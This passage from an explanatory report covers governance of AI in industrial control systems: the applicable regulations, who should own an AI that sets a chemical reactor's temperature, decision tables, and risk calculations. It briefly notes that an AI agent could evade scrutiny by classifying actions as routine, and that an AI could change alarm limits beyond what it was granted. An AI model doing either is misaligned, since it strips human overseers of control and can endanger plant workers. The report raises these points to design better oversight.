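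NIS2 applies to both companies. Electricity is among its most critical sectors, and a large utility is normally an "essential" entity. Chemical production is in a second group, so the reactor's owner would usually be an "important" entity if it has at least 50 staff or is large enough financially. The maximum fine must be at least the higher of €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities, and the higher of €7 million or 1.4% for important ones. If an essential entity ignores enforcement orders, authorities can also seek to temporarily ban its chief executive from managerial functions.

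The directive's security duties cover the networks and information systems that a company uses in its work. These clearly include an AI server between the office and the plant, although the duties don't single out AI. The security measures must include risk analysis, access control and supply chain security, so the board of the reactor's owner would approve the policy that governs the live link to the order system, even if the board never discussed the link.

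NIS2 also requires an "all-hazards" approach, which covers human error and physical events as well as attacks, but this approach is meant to protect the company's systems and services. A board could approve excellent access controls for the AI without asking whether the emergency cooling works at 90 °C, and NIS2 does not require the board to consult anyone who knows.

### The senior manager in North American grid rules

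The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for companies that run the high-voltage grid. CIP-003 requires each company to identify a "CIP Senior Manager" by name and to document any change within 30 days. NERC defines this person as a single senior official with overall authority and responsibility for leading the company's compliance with the CIP standards.

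The manager approves the main cybersecurity policies at least once every 15 months. Where the standards allow, the manager can delegate specific actions, but the company must record who received the authority and for which actions. An inspector can therefore find out from written records who approved a policy, which none of the other instruments guarantees so directly.

The CIP standards contain no separate rules for AI. Whether they apply to an AI system depends on its possible effect on the grid. Broadly, they protect equipment whose loss, degradation or misuse would affect the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes. AI that sends setpoints to a large power station could easily meet that test, while AI that plans next month's maintenance probably wouldn't. An AI system that advises control-room staff falls between the two, because its effect depends on how quickly they follow its advice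 and what else they can consult.

The CIP standards mostly cover the high-voltage grid, so AI on a city's local distribution lines may fall outside them. The CIP Senior Manager is responsible for compliance with the security rules, not for whether the AI makes good decisions. If an AI system with correct passwords and approved connections sends a power station a harmful setpoint, the company might still have complied with every CIP requirement.

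### US process safety law

A rule that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 1992 most closely addresses the reactor's danger. It puts the duty on the employer. A company that holds listed hazardous chemicals above set quantities must record the safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature, and the consequences of going outside them. A team with expertise in engineering and process operations, including at least one employee who knows the particular process, must then study what could go wrong. The company must update and revalidate the study at least every five years.

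The rule does not mention AI, but it covers the same hazards whatever software sets the temperature. An inspector who visited the reactor after the price-feed error could ask why the study assumed a steady 80 °C when the AI could choose anything up to 90 °C. The employer would have to answer, whether the mistake came from the data-science team, the energy supplier or the vendor. The rule also requires the company to review many process changes before making them, which gives the process safety engineer another chance to learn about the AI.

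The rule does not require a cybersecurity or AI specialist on the study team, so the team could carefully examine a stuck valve or a failed pump without learning that three hundred sales staff can influence the setpoint.

The list of chemicals also leaves out many dangerous reactions. In 2002, the US Chemical Safety Board reported that more than half of 167 serious chemical-reaction accidents had involved substances that federal process safety rules did not cover. If the reactor uses an unlisted mixture, its owner may not have to carry out this study. The owner would still have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, but that duty does not require a hazard study or specify who should take part in one.

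OSHA can fine a company for each violation, and in 2025 the maximum for a wilful or repeated one was about $165,000. That may be less than the reactor's owner loses in a day of shutdown. An employer can also face criminal prosecution if a wilful violation causes a worker's death.

### Roles under IEC 62443-2-1

The current edition of IEC 62443-2-1, published in 2024, sets requirements for the operating company's security programme. It requires the company to define and assign security roles and responsibilities, and to train the people who hold them. The programme must also cover network connections, user access and security incidents. Other parts of the IEC 62443 series deal with products and suppliers.

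This is the most direct requirement to assign roles that could apply to the reactor wherever it is. The company would have to assign responsibility for the security of servers in the buffer network that neither IT nor OT considers its own, which would expose the problem. But the company can choose which posts hold the roles, and the standard covers only security roles. Deciding on a safe temperature range is a matter of functional safety, which IEC 61511 and other standards cover.

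The standard has no legal force by itself. A customer or insurer can demand compliance by contract, and a regulator can refer to it. A company that adopts it voluntarily but leaves roles unfilled risks little until a customer, auditor or court asks for the list of who holds them.

### One AI system under several rules

Suppose a large European utility installs a new AI system in 2028 that detects anomalies in grid data and advises the control room on when to disconnect a line. The system is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. The vendor must meet the requirements for providers, and the utility must assign competent people to oversee the AI. Under NIS2, the utility's board must approve and supervise the security measures that protect the AI. If the utility follows IEC 62443-2-1, it also assigns someone the security role for the AI's server.

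These people could all do their jobs and still disagree. Suppose the AI's recommendations become erratic. The shift supervisor, who oversees it under the AI Act, wants to switch it off. The security team suspects an intruder and wants to leave it running for an hour to trace the connection. The vendor's instructions recommend a restart, which would erase part of the evidence. The supervisor has the strongest legal position, because the Act requires the company to give the overseer authority and to suspend a system it has reason to believe is dangerous. But the company is also expected under NIS2 to handle the security incident properly, and neither law sets out who in the control room decides between these duties.

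At a comparable American utility, the CIP Senior Manager would have overall authority over compliance with the security standards. Those standards have no equivalent of Article 26, so they would not require the utility to appoint someone who understands the AI and can stop it. The European utility must appoint a competent overseer but does not need a single senior manager for security. A company that operates in both places could adopt both roles everywhere, but it would need to decide which one prevails.

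The owner's legal duties also depend on where the reactor is, even though the AI and the explosion hazard would be the same. In the Netherlands, the owner's board would have duties under NIS2, and the owner's main duty under the AI Act would probably be AI literacy. EU rules on major chemical accidents might also apply, depending on the quantities of dangerous substances on site. In Texas, the owner would have to carry out the hazard study if its chemicals were on OSHA's list, but its board would have no duties under NIS2.

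### Cases that fall between the rules

The clearest gap concerns the hypothetical reactor. The EU AI Act's list of critical infrastructure leaves out chemical plants, so an AI system can control a dangerous chemical process without being classified as high-risk. A conventional safety law may still require the company to study the process, but the AI Act would not require it to appoint a competent person to oversee the AI.

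Small companies can fall outside several rules at once. A chemical firm with 30 staff and modest revenue would usually be too small for NIS2. If the quantities in its reaction were also below the limits in major-accident rules, its duties would come mainly from general workplace safety law. Firms this small may also be the least likely to employ a separate process safety engineer or CISO, so one control engineer could approve, connect and monitor the AI.

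An AI system is harder to classify when nobody decided to connect it to plant controls. The control engineer's AI assistant gained access through an open session. Its provider never intended it as a safety component, the engineer didn't mean to change its purpose, and no manager knew it was there. If it altered the logic for a failed temperature sensor, the company could have broken its access rules under NIS2 or a change-review rule under process safety law. The AI Act's high-risk duties probably wouldn't apply, and the company would not have assigned anyone to oversee a system it didn't know it was using.

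## Choosing who is accountable for the AI system

The law mostly leaves the reactor's owner to decide who has the final say over its AI. The main candidates are the CISO, the plant manager, the process safety engineer, a chief AI officer and a joint committee. Five tests help to compare them:

- Do they understand what a wrong setpoint could do to the reactor?
- Can they stop the AI?
- Do they control the budget for safeguards, such as monitoring?
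- Can they see both the office network and the plant network?
- Are their pay and promotion independent of production targets?

The ratings below are judgements about a typical company.

| | Physical consequence | Power to stop | Budget | Sight of both networks | Independence from production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISO | Fails | Partly: can cut network links but can't run the reactor | Partly: pays for security tools, often not for plant equipment | Mostly passes, with gaps at the plant end | Passes |
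| Plant manager | Partly: knows the plant but relies on engineers for the chemistry | Passes | Passes | Fails: sees the plant side only | Fails |
| Process safety engineer | Passes | Fails: usually only advises | Fails | Fails | Partly: has no production bonus but may work for the plant manager |
| Chief AI officer | Fails | Partly: can withdraw the model | Partly: pays for AI projects | Partly: knows the data flows but not the firewalls | Partly: may have targets for savings from AI |
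| Joint committee | Passes with the right members | Fails: cannot meet quickly enough | Partly: members hold separate budgets | Passes | Partly: depends on the members |

### The CISO

Many companies would make the CISO accountable for the AI by default, since Fortinet's survey suggests that security chiefs often own OT security already. Weisberg, who had worked on a risk-assessment tool for Israel's national cyber directorate, argued in 2019 that CISOs should oversee ICS security because they are trained in managing risk, while business executives focus on productivity and reliability. The article, ISACA's *CISOs must address their blind spot for effective oversight of ICS security*, recommends a certificate for security managers that ISACA, a professional association, sells. *OT cybersecurity moves to CISO*, from the trade site IIoT World, also favours leadership by the CISO.

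Weisberg concedes that CISOs generally know little about OT processes and how sensitive those processes are to change, so they tend to overlook what could go wrong. Joe Weiss, an engineer who runs a control-systems consultancy, gives two examples in *Who's in Charge of OT Security*. In the first, a security team tested a gas turbine patch for security but not for its effect on the plant. The patch left the operator unable to see the turbine's status or shut it down from the console, so staff had to use emergency procedures. In the second, a security team at a large utility scanned critical substations without telling the staff who supported them. The scan disrupted hundreds of protective relays, which disconnect faulty equipment, and staff had to take the relays out of service and reboot them. Weiss doesn't name either company, so his account is hard to check.

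In Control's *Network security and engineering are still not on the same page* (2024), Weiss published an exchange with the CISO of one of the largest US water utilities, who disputed his broader criticism. The CISO denied that security professionals were neglecting OT and said that they and engineers had to protect these systems together. Weiss agreed, but said that companies generally leave the engineers out.

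A company could partly make up for the CISO's weakness by requiring the process safety engineer's agreement to anything that affects the reactor's temperature. The CISO would still need someone else to bring the reactor to a safe state after the AI stopped.

### The plant manager or operations executive

The plant manager can shut down the reactor, pay for a new sensor and order the control engineer to change a limit. Giving the plant control of its own security also has precedents. KuppingerCole's *Operational technology security* quotes an earlier edition of NIST's guide that let security managers report to a plant superintendent. Weiss praises ISA TR84.00.09, the International Society of Automation's technical report on cybersecurity in safety systems. He says that OT may delegate security tasks to IT as a service provider, and that the report gives the CISO no role.

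A vice-president of operations has similar powers over several plants and can settle disputes between them. But NSPE, the US society of professional engineers, says that vice-presidents who run areas such as power production and refining typically have no input on the cybersecurity of their control systems. Regular reports from the CISO and a right to see the AI server's connections would help.

The production bonus is a harder problem to fix. If running the reactor hotter fills orders faster, the plant manager gains from the same setpoints that worry the process safety engineer. The company could leave the extra output produced by using the AI out of the bonus calculation, but the plant manager would still be under pressure from waiting customers. Giving a veto to someone without a production target is probably more reliable. BP's experience with giving refinery managers wide discretion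 is a reason not to rely on the plant manager's judgement alone.

### The process safety engineer

The process safety engineer is the person most likely to recognise that 90 °C is dangerous with a fouled cooling jacket. But this engineer usually has no budget, can't order a shutdown on production's behalf and doesn't know who can enter orders on the office network. A company could give the engineer all of this, but that would turn a specialist into a second plant manager.

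The engineer would also lose some independence as a reviewer, because if they chose the AI and answered for its results, they would be judging their own decision when they updated the hazard study. Giving the engineer a veto over dangerous decisions would use their knowledge without creating this conflict. The veto works only if the plant manager can't punish them for using it, so someone outside the plant should set their pay.

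### A chief AI officer

Some companies have a chief AI officer, who oversees AI across the business. This person can keep a list of every AI system, notice when a model that failed in one place is running in another, and question a vendor's accuracy figures. These skills are useful at the reactor, where the data-science team measured success by cost per tonne.

However, a chief AI officer may have no experience of chemical plants and may have promised the board savings from AI. CISA and its partners do not list the officer among the people who should help govern AI in OT. A company could reduce this conflict of interest by judging the officer on safe operation as well as AI adoption. Even then, the officer seems better suited to setting company-wide rules for testing and record-keeping than to deciding how hot a reactor may get.

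### A joint committee

Brockway (2026), in *We've Seen This Movie*, argues for a single company-wide body that includes both IT and OT leaders from the start. Without one, he expects the two sides to write separate AI policies, set up separate review boards and define acceptable risk differently. He wrote the piece for TrustedSec, a security consultancy that sells advice on this problem. An ISACA newsletter article similarly recommends that cybersecurity, control engineering, operations and compliance all be represented. Neither proposal specifically includes process safety, and neither does the joint guidance on AI in OT.

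A committee with the right members has more relevant knowledge than any one executive, but it can't decide within minutes whether to stop the AI. Each member may also assume that someone else has checked the difficult part. Organizations usually fix these problems by giving the chair the final vote and letting control room staff stop the AI without asking permission, which leaves the committee advising one accountable person.

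### One accountable person or several

Weiss writes that "one person must ultimately be in charge" of OT security, and suggests the chief risk officer, an executive who oversees risk across the company. This person could draw on both IT and OT staff and would usually have no production target. But a chief risk officer may be as far from the reactor as the CISO, and smaller companies often don't have one. Weiss also recommends that network staff and engineers share responsibility and authority for security, but doesn't explain how this fits with having one person in charge.

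The argument for a single owner is strongest when no one department is clearly responsible for an accident. Brockway describes a maintenance team that loads a stamping press's manuals and fault history into a small AI model beside the machine. Downtime falls, but nobody in the company's security department knows that the model exists or what it may recommend. If the model contributed to an injury, there might be nobody accountable for both the machine and the software.

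AI agents can make this problem worse. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the Australian agency ASD's ACSC and its partners, describes several agents that work together to approve payments or update records. When the result is wrong, fragmented logs and a long chain of small decisions make it hard to find the cause or assign responsibility. A company that waits until after an accident to decide who is accountable may therefore never reach a convincing answer.

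No candidate passes all five tests, and how much each test matters depends on the decision. Approving a data link mainly requires knowledge of both networks, while setting a maximum temperature requires understanding the reaction. Brockway separates who sets the rules from who carries them out on the plant's own equipment. A company can apply the same idea to individual decisions, giving each to the person best placed to make it.

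Dividing the decisions leaves a gap, because some dangerous events don't begin with a decision. The price-feed error, for example, began with the energy supplier. If people were accountable only for the decisions on their list, nobody would be accountable for the reactor running at 90 °C for weeks.

For the reactor, the most workable arrangement is probably to make the plant manager accountable for the AI as a whole, including anything the company forgot to assign, and to give other people the final say on a few specific decisions. Briefing a plant manager on the network is easier than giving a CISO command of a reactor, and other people's vetoes can limit the influence of the production bonus. The case for making the CISO accountable would be stronger for an AI tool that only looks for intruders.

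A plant manager has much less reason to object to being held accountable for temperature limits that somebody else sets if the manager can always refuse to run the AI within those limits.

### Accountability on paper

Making a plant manager or CISO accountable for an AI system achieves little if that person can't find out what the system is doing or stop it. The podcast Industrial Cybersecurity Insider describes the CISO's position as "responsibility without authority", because plants measured on uptime resist security work. A later episode, *Who Actually Owns OT Cybersecurity?* (2026), adds that the work often falls to plant-floor teams and their equipment suppliers. The CISO may therefore answer to the board for work that other people do and that the plant can refuse.

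The owner may also lack information about the AI system. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) that most organisations can't say what their AI systems have access to or who is responsible when they cause harm. Even an owner who has a list of the AI system's connections may not know the rules it follows. Suppose someone on the data-science team adds an instruction to the reactor's AI: "Give rush orders priority unless the chillers are near capacity." This is a safety rule because it determines when the AI stops heating the reactor, but nobody has defined "near capacity" and the process safety engineer has never seen the instruction.

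Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, call the accumulation of such rules "rule debt". The rules have no formal owner, version history or test record, and the organisation eventually has to find them and reconcile them with its official policy. Hydari and Muzaffar also point out that a company can hand a task to an outside AI agent while remaining responsible for the result. Their paper is theoretical, with illustrations from areas such as law, auditing and procurement, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is in plants.

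Several organisations propose ways to close the gap between responsibility and power. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that companies set out legal accountability and ownership of risk in policy. They also want people, not the AI agent, to decide which actions need human approval, because the agent could otherwise avoid its owner's scrutiny by classifying an action as routine. ISACA says that a human override should be a real capability that operators are "trained and authorized to use". In *5 principles for unlocking operational resilience*, Rockwell Automation, which sells automation equipment, links ownership of risk to the authority to act.

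At the reactor, the plant manager's written appointment should therefore include:

- the right to stop the AI without asking headquarters;
- money for monitoring and for staff to run the reactor without the AI;
- access to the AI's logs, its instructions and a current list of what it can write to;
- time for training, and a named deputy with the same powers.

The company should also check that the arrangement works. The SANS Institute recommends tabletop exercises based on real plant conditions, partly because they can reveal how people make decisions under pressure. During an exercise, the organiser could ask the plant manager, without warning, which setpoints the AI can change and how to stop it that night. If the manager has to phone the vendor for the answer, they are not accountable for the system in practice.

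### A division of decisions for the reactor

The table below is a reasoned illustration, not a standard. "Must agree" means the decision can't go ahead without that person's consent. Someone with a veto can block or reverse the decision but doesn't have to consent in advance. The table adds one post, a head of process safety at headquarters who does not report to the plant manager.

| Decision | Who decides | Who must agree | Who is consulted | Who can veto |
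|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the AI | Plant manager | CISO | Process safety engineer, control engineer, data-science team, control-room operators | Nobody |
| Granting read access | CISO | Control engineer | Data-science team, vendor | Process safety engineer, if the link touches the safety instrumented system |
| Granting write access | Plant manager | CISO, control engineer, process safety engineer | Control-room operators, data-science team, vendor | Head of process safety |
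| Setting limits | Process safety engineer | Control engineer | Control-room operators, maintenance staff, data-science team | Plant manager, if the limits seem too wide; head of process safety |
| Approving model updates | Control engineer | CISO, process safety engineer | Data-science team, vendor, control-room operators | Plant manager |
| Disconnecting | Control-room operator | Nobody | CISO's staff and control engineer, if there is time | Nobody |
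| Reconnecting | Plant manager | CISO, process safety engineer | Control engineer, data-science team, vendor | Control-room operator on shift |
| Reporting an incident | CISO or plant manager, each independently | Nobody | Process safety engineer, lawyers, vendor | Nobody |

Nobody has a veto over buying the AI, because buying it doesn't connect it to anything. The process safety engineer should still raise any concerns before the company signs the contract, since managers who have paid for the AI will want to use it. Giving the AI read access requires the control engineer's agreement, because even collecting data can disrupt a plant, as Weiss's account of the substation scan suggests.

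The process safety engineer sets the limits, so the company can't let the AI choose 90 °C without telling the person whose hazard study assumed 80 °C. The plant manager can reject limits that seem too wide, but can't widen them to fill an order. If the process safety engineer doesn't agree to a decision, the plant manager can appeal to the head of process safety. Appeals against the CISO go to the chief executive.

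One person can decide to stop the AI, but three must agree to restart it, because an unnecessary stop usually costs the plant some money, while restarting too early could leave an intruder in control. The Saudi plant hit by Triton restarted while the intruders were still active. The operator on shift can also refuse to hand the reactor back to the AI, perhaps because a pump is making an odd noise that the people approving the restart have not heard.

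Two people can each decide to report an incident. If either of them thinks the law requires a report, the company makes one, even if the other disagrees.

### The CISO demands an urgent disconnection

At 2 a.m., the CISO's staff find an intruder on the AI's server, and the CISO wants to cut the connection immediately. The reactor is at 88 °C, and engineers have programmed the controller to cool it to 80 °C if the AI disconnects. The control-room operator wants ten minutes to reduce the flow of raw material first. A sudden drop in temperature would slow the reaction while material kept flowing in, and the unreacted material could build up and later react all at once.

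Both have a point, since the intruder could use those ten minutes to change the setpoint. The table gives the decision to the operator, who may have a better option than waiting. If the controller has a local mode, the operator can switch to it so that the controller ignores the AI and holds 88 °C. The CISO's staff can then cut the connection without disturbing the process, and the operator can lower the temperature gradually. The CISO can also close the office-side firewall without the operator's consent if the engineers have confirmed that the AI can run safely without new orders. This may shut the intruder out, but malicious software already on the server could keep running.

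If the operator hesitates, the CISO can phone the plant manager, who can order the AI off. If the intruder may have falsified the readings on the screens, the case for a gradual change is much weaker, because the operator would be adjusting the reactor without knowing its actual state. The operator should then trip the safety instrumented system, as long as its separate sensors and valves are still trustworthy.

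The company should settle this order of authority before an attack. ISASecure (2024) reports that participants in an industrial incident exercise wanted a written chart of roles and clearer procedures on who made the final decision and when executives had to approve an action. The existing emergency plan may not help, because companies often write such plans for office systems. Public Safety Canada's *Developing an Operational Technology and Information Technology Incident Response Plan* assumes that a company has an IT plan that doesn't yet cover OT.

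### One AI system serves ten plants

Suppose the company extends the AI to ten plants, each with its own reactor and manager. If every plant manager could veto a model update, one of them could block an improvement that the other nine need. If headquarters made every decision, it could set the same temperature range for all ten reactors, even though their cooling systems differ.

Brockway suggests three tiers. Headquarters writes one policy, regions or divisions build the approval and monitoring processes, and each plant decides how to meet the policy on its own equipment. He says some large international companies already govern themselves this way, but he doesn't name any or show that they have fewer accidents.

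Under this approach, the vice-president of operations would buy the AI and be accountable for the shared model. Each plant would still decide on its own write access, limits, disconnection and reconnection. Headquarters could approve an update for general use, but each control engineer would choose when to install it. The plants would then run different versions for a while. This makes faults harder to trace, but it keeps a bad update from reaching all ten reactors on the same day.

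The plants would not be fully independent, however. If the AI divides orders among them and one plant disconnects, the AI may move that plant's work to the other nine and heat their reactors. Each process safety engineer therefore has to set limits that are safe even when several other plants are offline. The first plant to disconnect should also warn the rest, since a fault in the shared model could affect them too. If an intruder takes over the shared server, the CISO can order every plant to disconnect, but ten control-room operators have to carry out the order, each at a pace that is safe for their own reactors.

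### A small water utility with no CISO

A town's water utility might have a general manager, six treatment operators and an IT contractor who visits once a week. A vendor might offer it an AI system that sets the chlorine dose. Too little chlorine can leave harmful microbes in the water, and too much can make it unsafe to drink. The utility can't fill eight posts, so it has to reduce the number of decisions.

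The easiest option is to deny the AI write access to the control system. At a water treatment plant, the AI recommends a dose, and a treatment operator enters it after checking a separate chlorine reading. The general manager is accountable for the AI, the senior treatment operator sets the permitted range, and the IT contractor checks the connection. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to start AI agents on clearly defined, low-risk tasks.

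If the utility later wants the AI to set the dose itself, at least two people should have to agree, one of them from outside the utility. An engineer from a larger utility nearby could review the limits, perhaps in exchange for some other help. The vendor should answer questions but shouldn't count as the second person, because it profits from the sale. The same two people should approve a reconnection.

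Any treatment operator should be able to disconnect the AI without help, using a switch or labelled cable that works when the contractor is away. According to Weiss, Russian hackers broke into the software that controlled a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024. The tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes before officials took the system offline and regained control. Half an hour could be too long to regain control of a chlorine pump, so the night-shift operator shouldn't need to reach the general manager before disconnecting the AI.

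## Approving a connection and every later change

At the hypothetical reactor, the plant manager can let the AI write to the controls only if the CISO, the control engineer and the process safety engineer agree. Suppose the AI has so far only proposed setpoints, and the data-science team now asks to let it set the temperature directly, between 70 and 90 °C. Each of the four decision-makers needs information that someone else has. The table shows the steps from proposal to live use.

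| Step | Who supplies what | A finding that should stop the request |
|---|---|---|
| Business case | Data-science team: the expected saving. Control engineer: what a conventional controller would save. | The conventional controller saves nearly as much |
| Inventory | Vendor: every input and command the software supports. Control engineer: every command the controller accepts. CISO's staff: accounts and network paths. | Nobody can say what the AI is able to change |
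| Hazard review | Process safety engineer: dangerous conditions and safeguards. Maintenance staff: the state of the cooling jacket. Data-science team: how the model fails. | The estimated risk is above the company's target |
| Security risk assessment | CISO's staff: possible ways in. Control engineer: the plant network. Process safety engineer: the worst consequences. | One route leads to both the AI and the safety instrumented system |
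| Testing off the plant | Vendor: a test copy. Control engineer: a spare controller and a simulated reactor. Control-room operators: attempts to take over. | A dangerous setpoint gets through |
| Joint sign-off | Each reviewer: a signed statement about their own part | An objection remains open |
| Commissioning | Control engineer: the approved version. CISO's staff: the final list of accounts. | The installed system differs from the approved one |

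### Business case and inventory

The data-science team should write down the result it expects before testing starts, so it can't pick a flattering measure afterwards. In the fictional generator example from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the AI has to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and its data collection must stay below 80% of the network's capacity. At the reactor, the team might promise to use 8% less electricity per tonne. If the control engineer finds that a conventional controller could save 6%, the extra 2% has to be worth the cost of the reviews and the added risk.

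The inventory lists every value the AI reads, every command it can send, and who can change each one. Somebody reading an entry such as "energy price, per megawatt-hour, sent by the supplier" might ask what happens if the supplier changes the unit.

The inventory also has to cover commands that the AI can send but doesn't need. Suppose the vendor's installer gave the AI's account the standard engineering role, which can change alarm limits as well as setpoints, although the data-science team never asked for this. The AI, or an intruder on its server, could then move the high-temperature alarm from 95 °C to 120 °C, above the temperature at which emergency cooling starts.

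CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn about data leaving the plant, because network diagrams and control logic stay useful to attackers for years and a model trained on temperature readings may retain traces of those readings. They advise companies to find out where a vendor stores such data and who can see it. They also prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out, so that the AI never has a standing connection into the plant.

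That advice suits an AI that only analyses data. An AI that sets the temperature has to send data back, so the control engineer and the CISO's staff would need to design a separate return path. That path could pass through the existing buffer network, as the agencies recommend for any new connection, and accept only one number, from one account.

### A layer-of-protection calculation

The process safety engineer can now estimate how much risk the AI adds. A common method is layer-of-protection analysis, which gives an answer accurate to about a factor of ten. A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop a hazardous event and is independent of the event's cause and of the other safeguards. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when needed. The calculation is:

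*frequency of the accident = initiating events per year × each safeguard's probability of failure on demand*

All the figures in this example are assumed. Existing causes, such as a failed cooling pump, start a dangerous temperature rise 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years. The alarm and the control-room operator's response fail one time in ten, and the safety instrumented system fails one time in a hundred. The expected rate is therefore 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00005 explosions a year, or one in 20,000 years. The reactor meets the company's target of no more than 0.0001 a year.

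The engineer then assumes that the AI chooses a dangerous setpoint 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years.

| Arrangement (all figures assumed) | Added by the AI, per year | Total with existing causes | Target of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI has no write access | 0 | 0.00005 | Met |
| The AI sets the temperature and can change alarm limits | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 0.00105 | Missed by a factor of ten |
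| The AI can't change alarm limits | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 0.00015 | Missed |
| An independent device also limits the setpoint, and fails one time in ten | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 | 0.00006 | Met |

The second row leaves out the alarm because the AI that causes the danger could also have disabled it. Removing one permission that nobody requested cuts the AI's contribution by a factor of ten, with almost no downside. But the total is still too high, because the AI remains a new cause of overheating and existing causes already use up half the target. The company needs either another safeguard, a better safety instrumented system, or an AI without write access.

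Beedle (2020) treats an alarm the same way in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, in an example about an overfilled vessel. When the vessel's level control fails, the high-level alarm gets no credit because it belongs to the failed loop. The alarm does get credit when the cause is an operator's mistake during start-up.

The choice of target matters as much as any of these figures. Beedle says companies typically set the target frequency for a single event that could kill a worker at between 0.0001 and 0.000001 a year. The reactor's target is at the lenient end of that range. If it were 0.00001, the plant would miss it even without the AI.

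### What independence demands

The multiplication depends on the safeguards being independent, which Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, call the method's most important rule. Bridges and Dowell helped create the method and now work for a consultancy that sells studies using it. The paper says that a company can count two ordinary control loops as two safeguards only if the loops have separate sensors, input cards, processors, output cards and valves. Beedle argues instead that separate input and output cards may be enough, because a processor failure would probably disrupt the whole plant and be obvious.

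Beedle's argument works less well for the reactor's AI. A failed processor may stop the plant, but a processor that passes on a bad setpoint keeps running normally. The setpoint limiter should therefore be a separate device that the AI's account can't write to.

IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems, also limits how much risk reduction a company can claim from its ordinary control system. Kenexis, an engineering consultancy, explains on its podcast that an ordinary control function can reduce risk by a factor of ten at most, and that only two such functions can appear in one scenario. A control fault that starts the scenario takes up one of the two. If the AI counts as part of the control system, the company can't claim credit for both an alarm and a limiter in that system.

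Several other mistakes could make the last row of the table too optimistic:

- **Counting the operator twice.** The company might want to add the operator's approval of each setpoint as another safeguard. Bridges and colleagues don't allow the same shift team to appear twice in one scenario, so the operator can count for the approval or for the alarm response, but not both.
- **Ignoring bypasses.** Studies at several companies found that relief valves failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time, but that staff had left a nearby isolation valve shut between 1% and 4% of the time. At the reactor, a safety function that a technician forgot to switch back on after maintenance is equally useless.
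- **Forgetting shared supplies.** HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, counts the utilities that a safety function needs as part of the safety system. If the emergency cooling line draws on the same chillers that the AI is already running at full load, the AI can weaken the last safeguard without touching it.
- **Setting the limiter too high.** A limiter set at 90 °C would not have stopped the price-feed error. The process safety engineer has to choose a value that is safe with the dirtiest cooling jacket the plant allows.

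The emergency cooling must also be able to stop a reaction that starts from the AI's highest permitted temperature. If it can't stop one from 90 °C, its probability of failure in that scenario is 1 instead of 0.01, however reliable its valves are. Bridges and colleagues say engineers must use fault trees or event trees, which can represent shared causes, when safeguards depend on each other like this.

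### Estimating the AI's error rate

The weakest figure in the calculation is the AI's error rate of 0.1 a year. Engineers routinely assume that an ordinary control loop fails dangerously that often, though Beedle suspects the assumption is too pessimistic. At that rate, a site with 200 loops would have a dangerous failure every couple of weeks, which seems too often. But a company that claims a much lower figure under IEC 61511 has to treat the loop as safety equipment, with all the testing that requires.

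Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems that set reactor temperatures, so the same figure could be far too low for them. The AI in the earlier example was right 99 times in 100, but about nine of its recommendations a year would have overheated the reactor. With nine dangerous setpoints a year instead of 0.1, even the last arrangement in the table would give a total of about 0.00095, almost ten times the target.

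Working out how many errors the company can tolerate is easier. After existing causes are counted, 0.00005 a year of the target remains for the AI. The alarm, the limiter and the safety instrumented system all fail together one time in 10,000, so the AI can make at most 0.5 dangerous errors a year, or one every two years. The data-science team then only has to show that the true rate is below that limit.

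Even this is hard to prove from experience. If errors happen at a constant rate, a year without one gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three a year. The team would need six error-free years in a row to show that it is below 0.5 a year, and might have to start again whenever it retrained the model. A simulator can cover thousands of years of operation, but only under the conditions its designers included. The rate probably isn't constant, since errors may cluster in August, when cooling is weakest.

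Deliberate attacks make the estimate even harder. Cusimano and Gale (2018), in *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*, point out that no database records how often cyber events happen, as databases do for equipment failures. They use likelihood to rank threats against each other. The 0.1 in the calculation should therefore cover only unintentional mistakes, and the company needs a separate assessment for intruders.

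Bridges and colleagues also warn that, in their experience, companies tend to overestimate risk and buy safety systems they don't need. The method's creators expected engineers to use it for only a small share of scenarios. Engineers need this calculation for an AI that can overheat a reactor, but probably not for one that forecasts pump maintenance.

### Zones, conduits and the security assessment

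The CISO's staff would assess the same request under IEC 62443-3-2, the international standard for security risk assessment of industrial control systems. The standard (IEC, 2020) requires a company to define the system it is assessing and divide it into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the communication paths between zones. The company must then assess the risk to each zone and conduit, set a target security level for each, and document the requirements.

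At the reactor, the order system, the AI's server and the controllers would each be in a different zone. The standard also requires safety equipment to have its own zone, or everything in its zone to be protected to the level the safety equipment needs. ISAGCA's *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021), a white paper from an industry alliance, includes cloud services in the risk assessment if they do the plant's work. The assessment would therefore cover an AI model on a vendor's server.

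In the first stage of the assessment, the team assumes an attack succeeds and asks how bad the result could be. In the second, it looks at who might attack, what weaknesses they could use and which defences exist. Patrick O'Brien, an engineer at the safety and security firm exida, describes both stages in ISAGCA's *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment According to ISA/IEC 62443-3-2*. He has seen companies hand plant staff a list of more than 300 possible ways into a system, which overwhelmed the people who knew the system best. He prefers to start with six broad categories, including software, communications and the supply chain.

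Cusimano and Gale recommend a workshop with operations, engineering, IT, and health and safety staff, run by an independent facilitator. The team usually starts from an accident in the existing hazard study and asks how an intruder could cause it. This links the security review to the hazard study, but it also carries over anything the hazard study missed. If that study covered only a steady 80 °C, the security team may not consider what happens at 90 °C with a fouled jacket.

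The reviews can miss each other in other ways:

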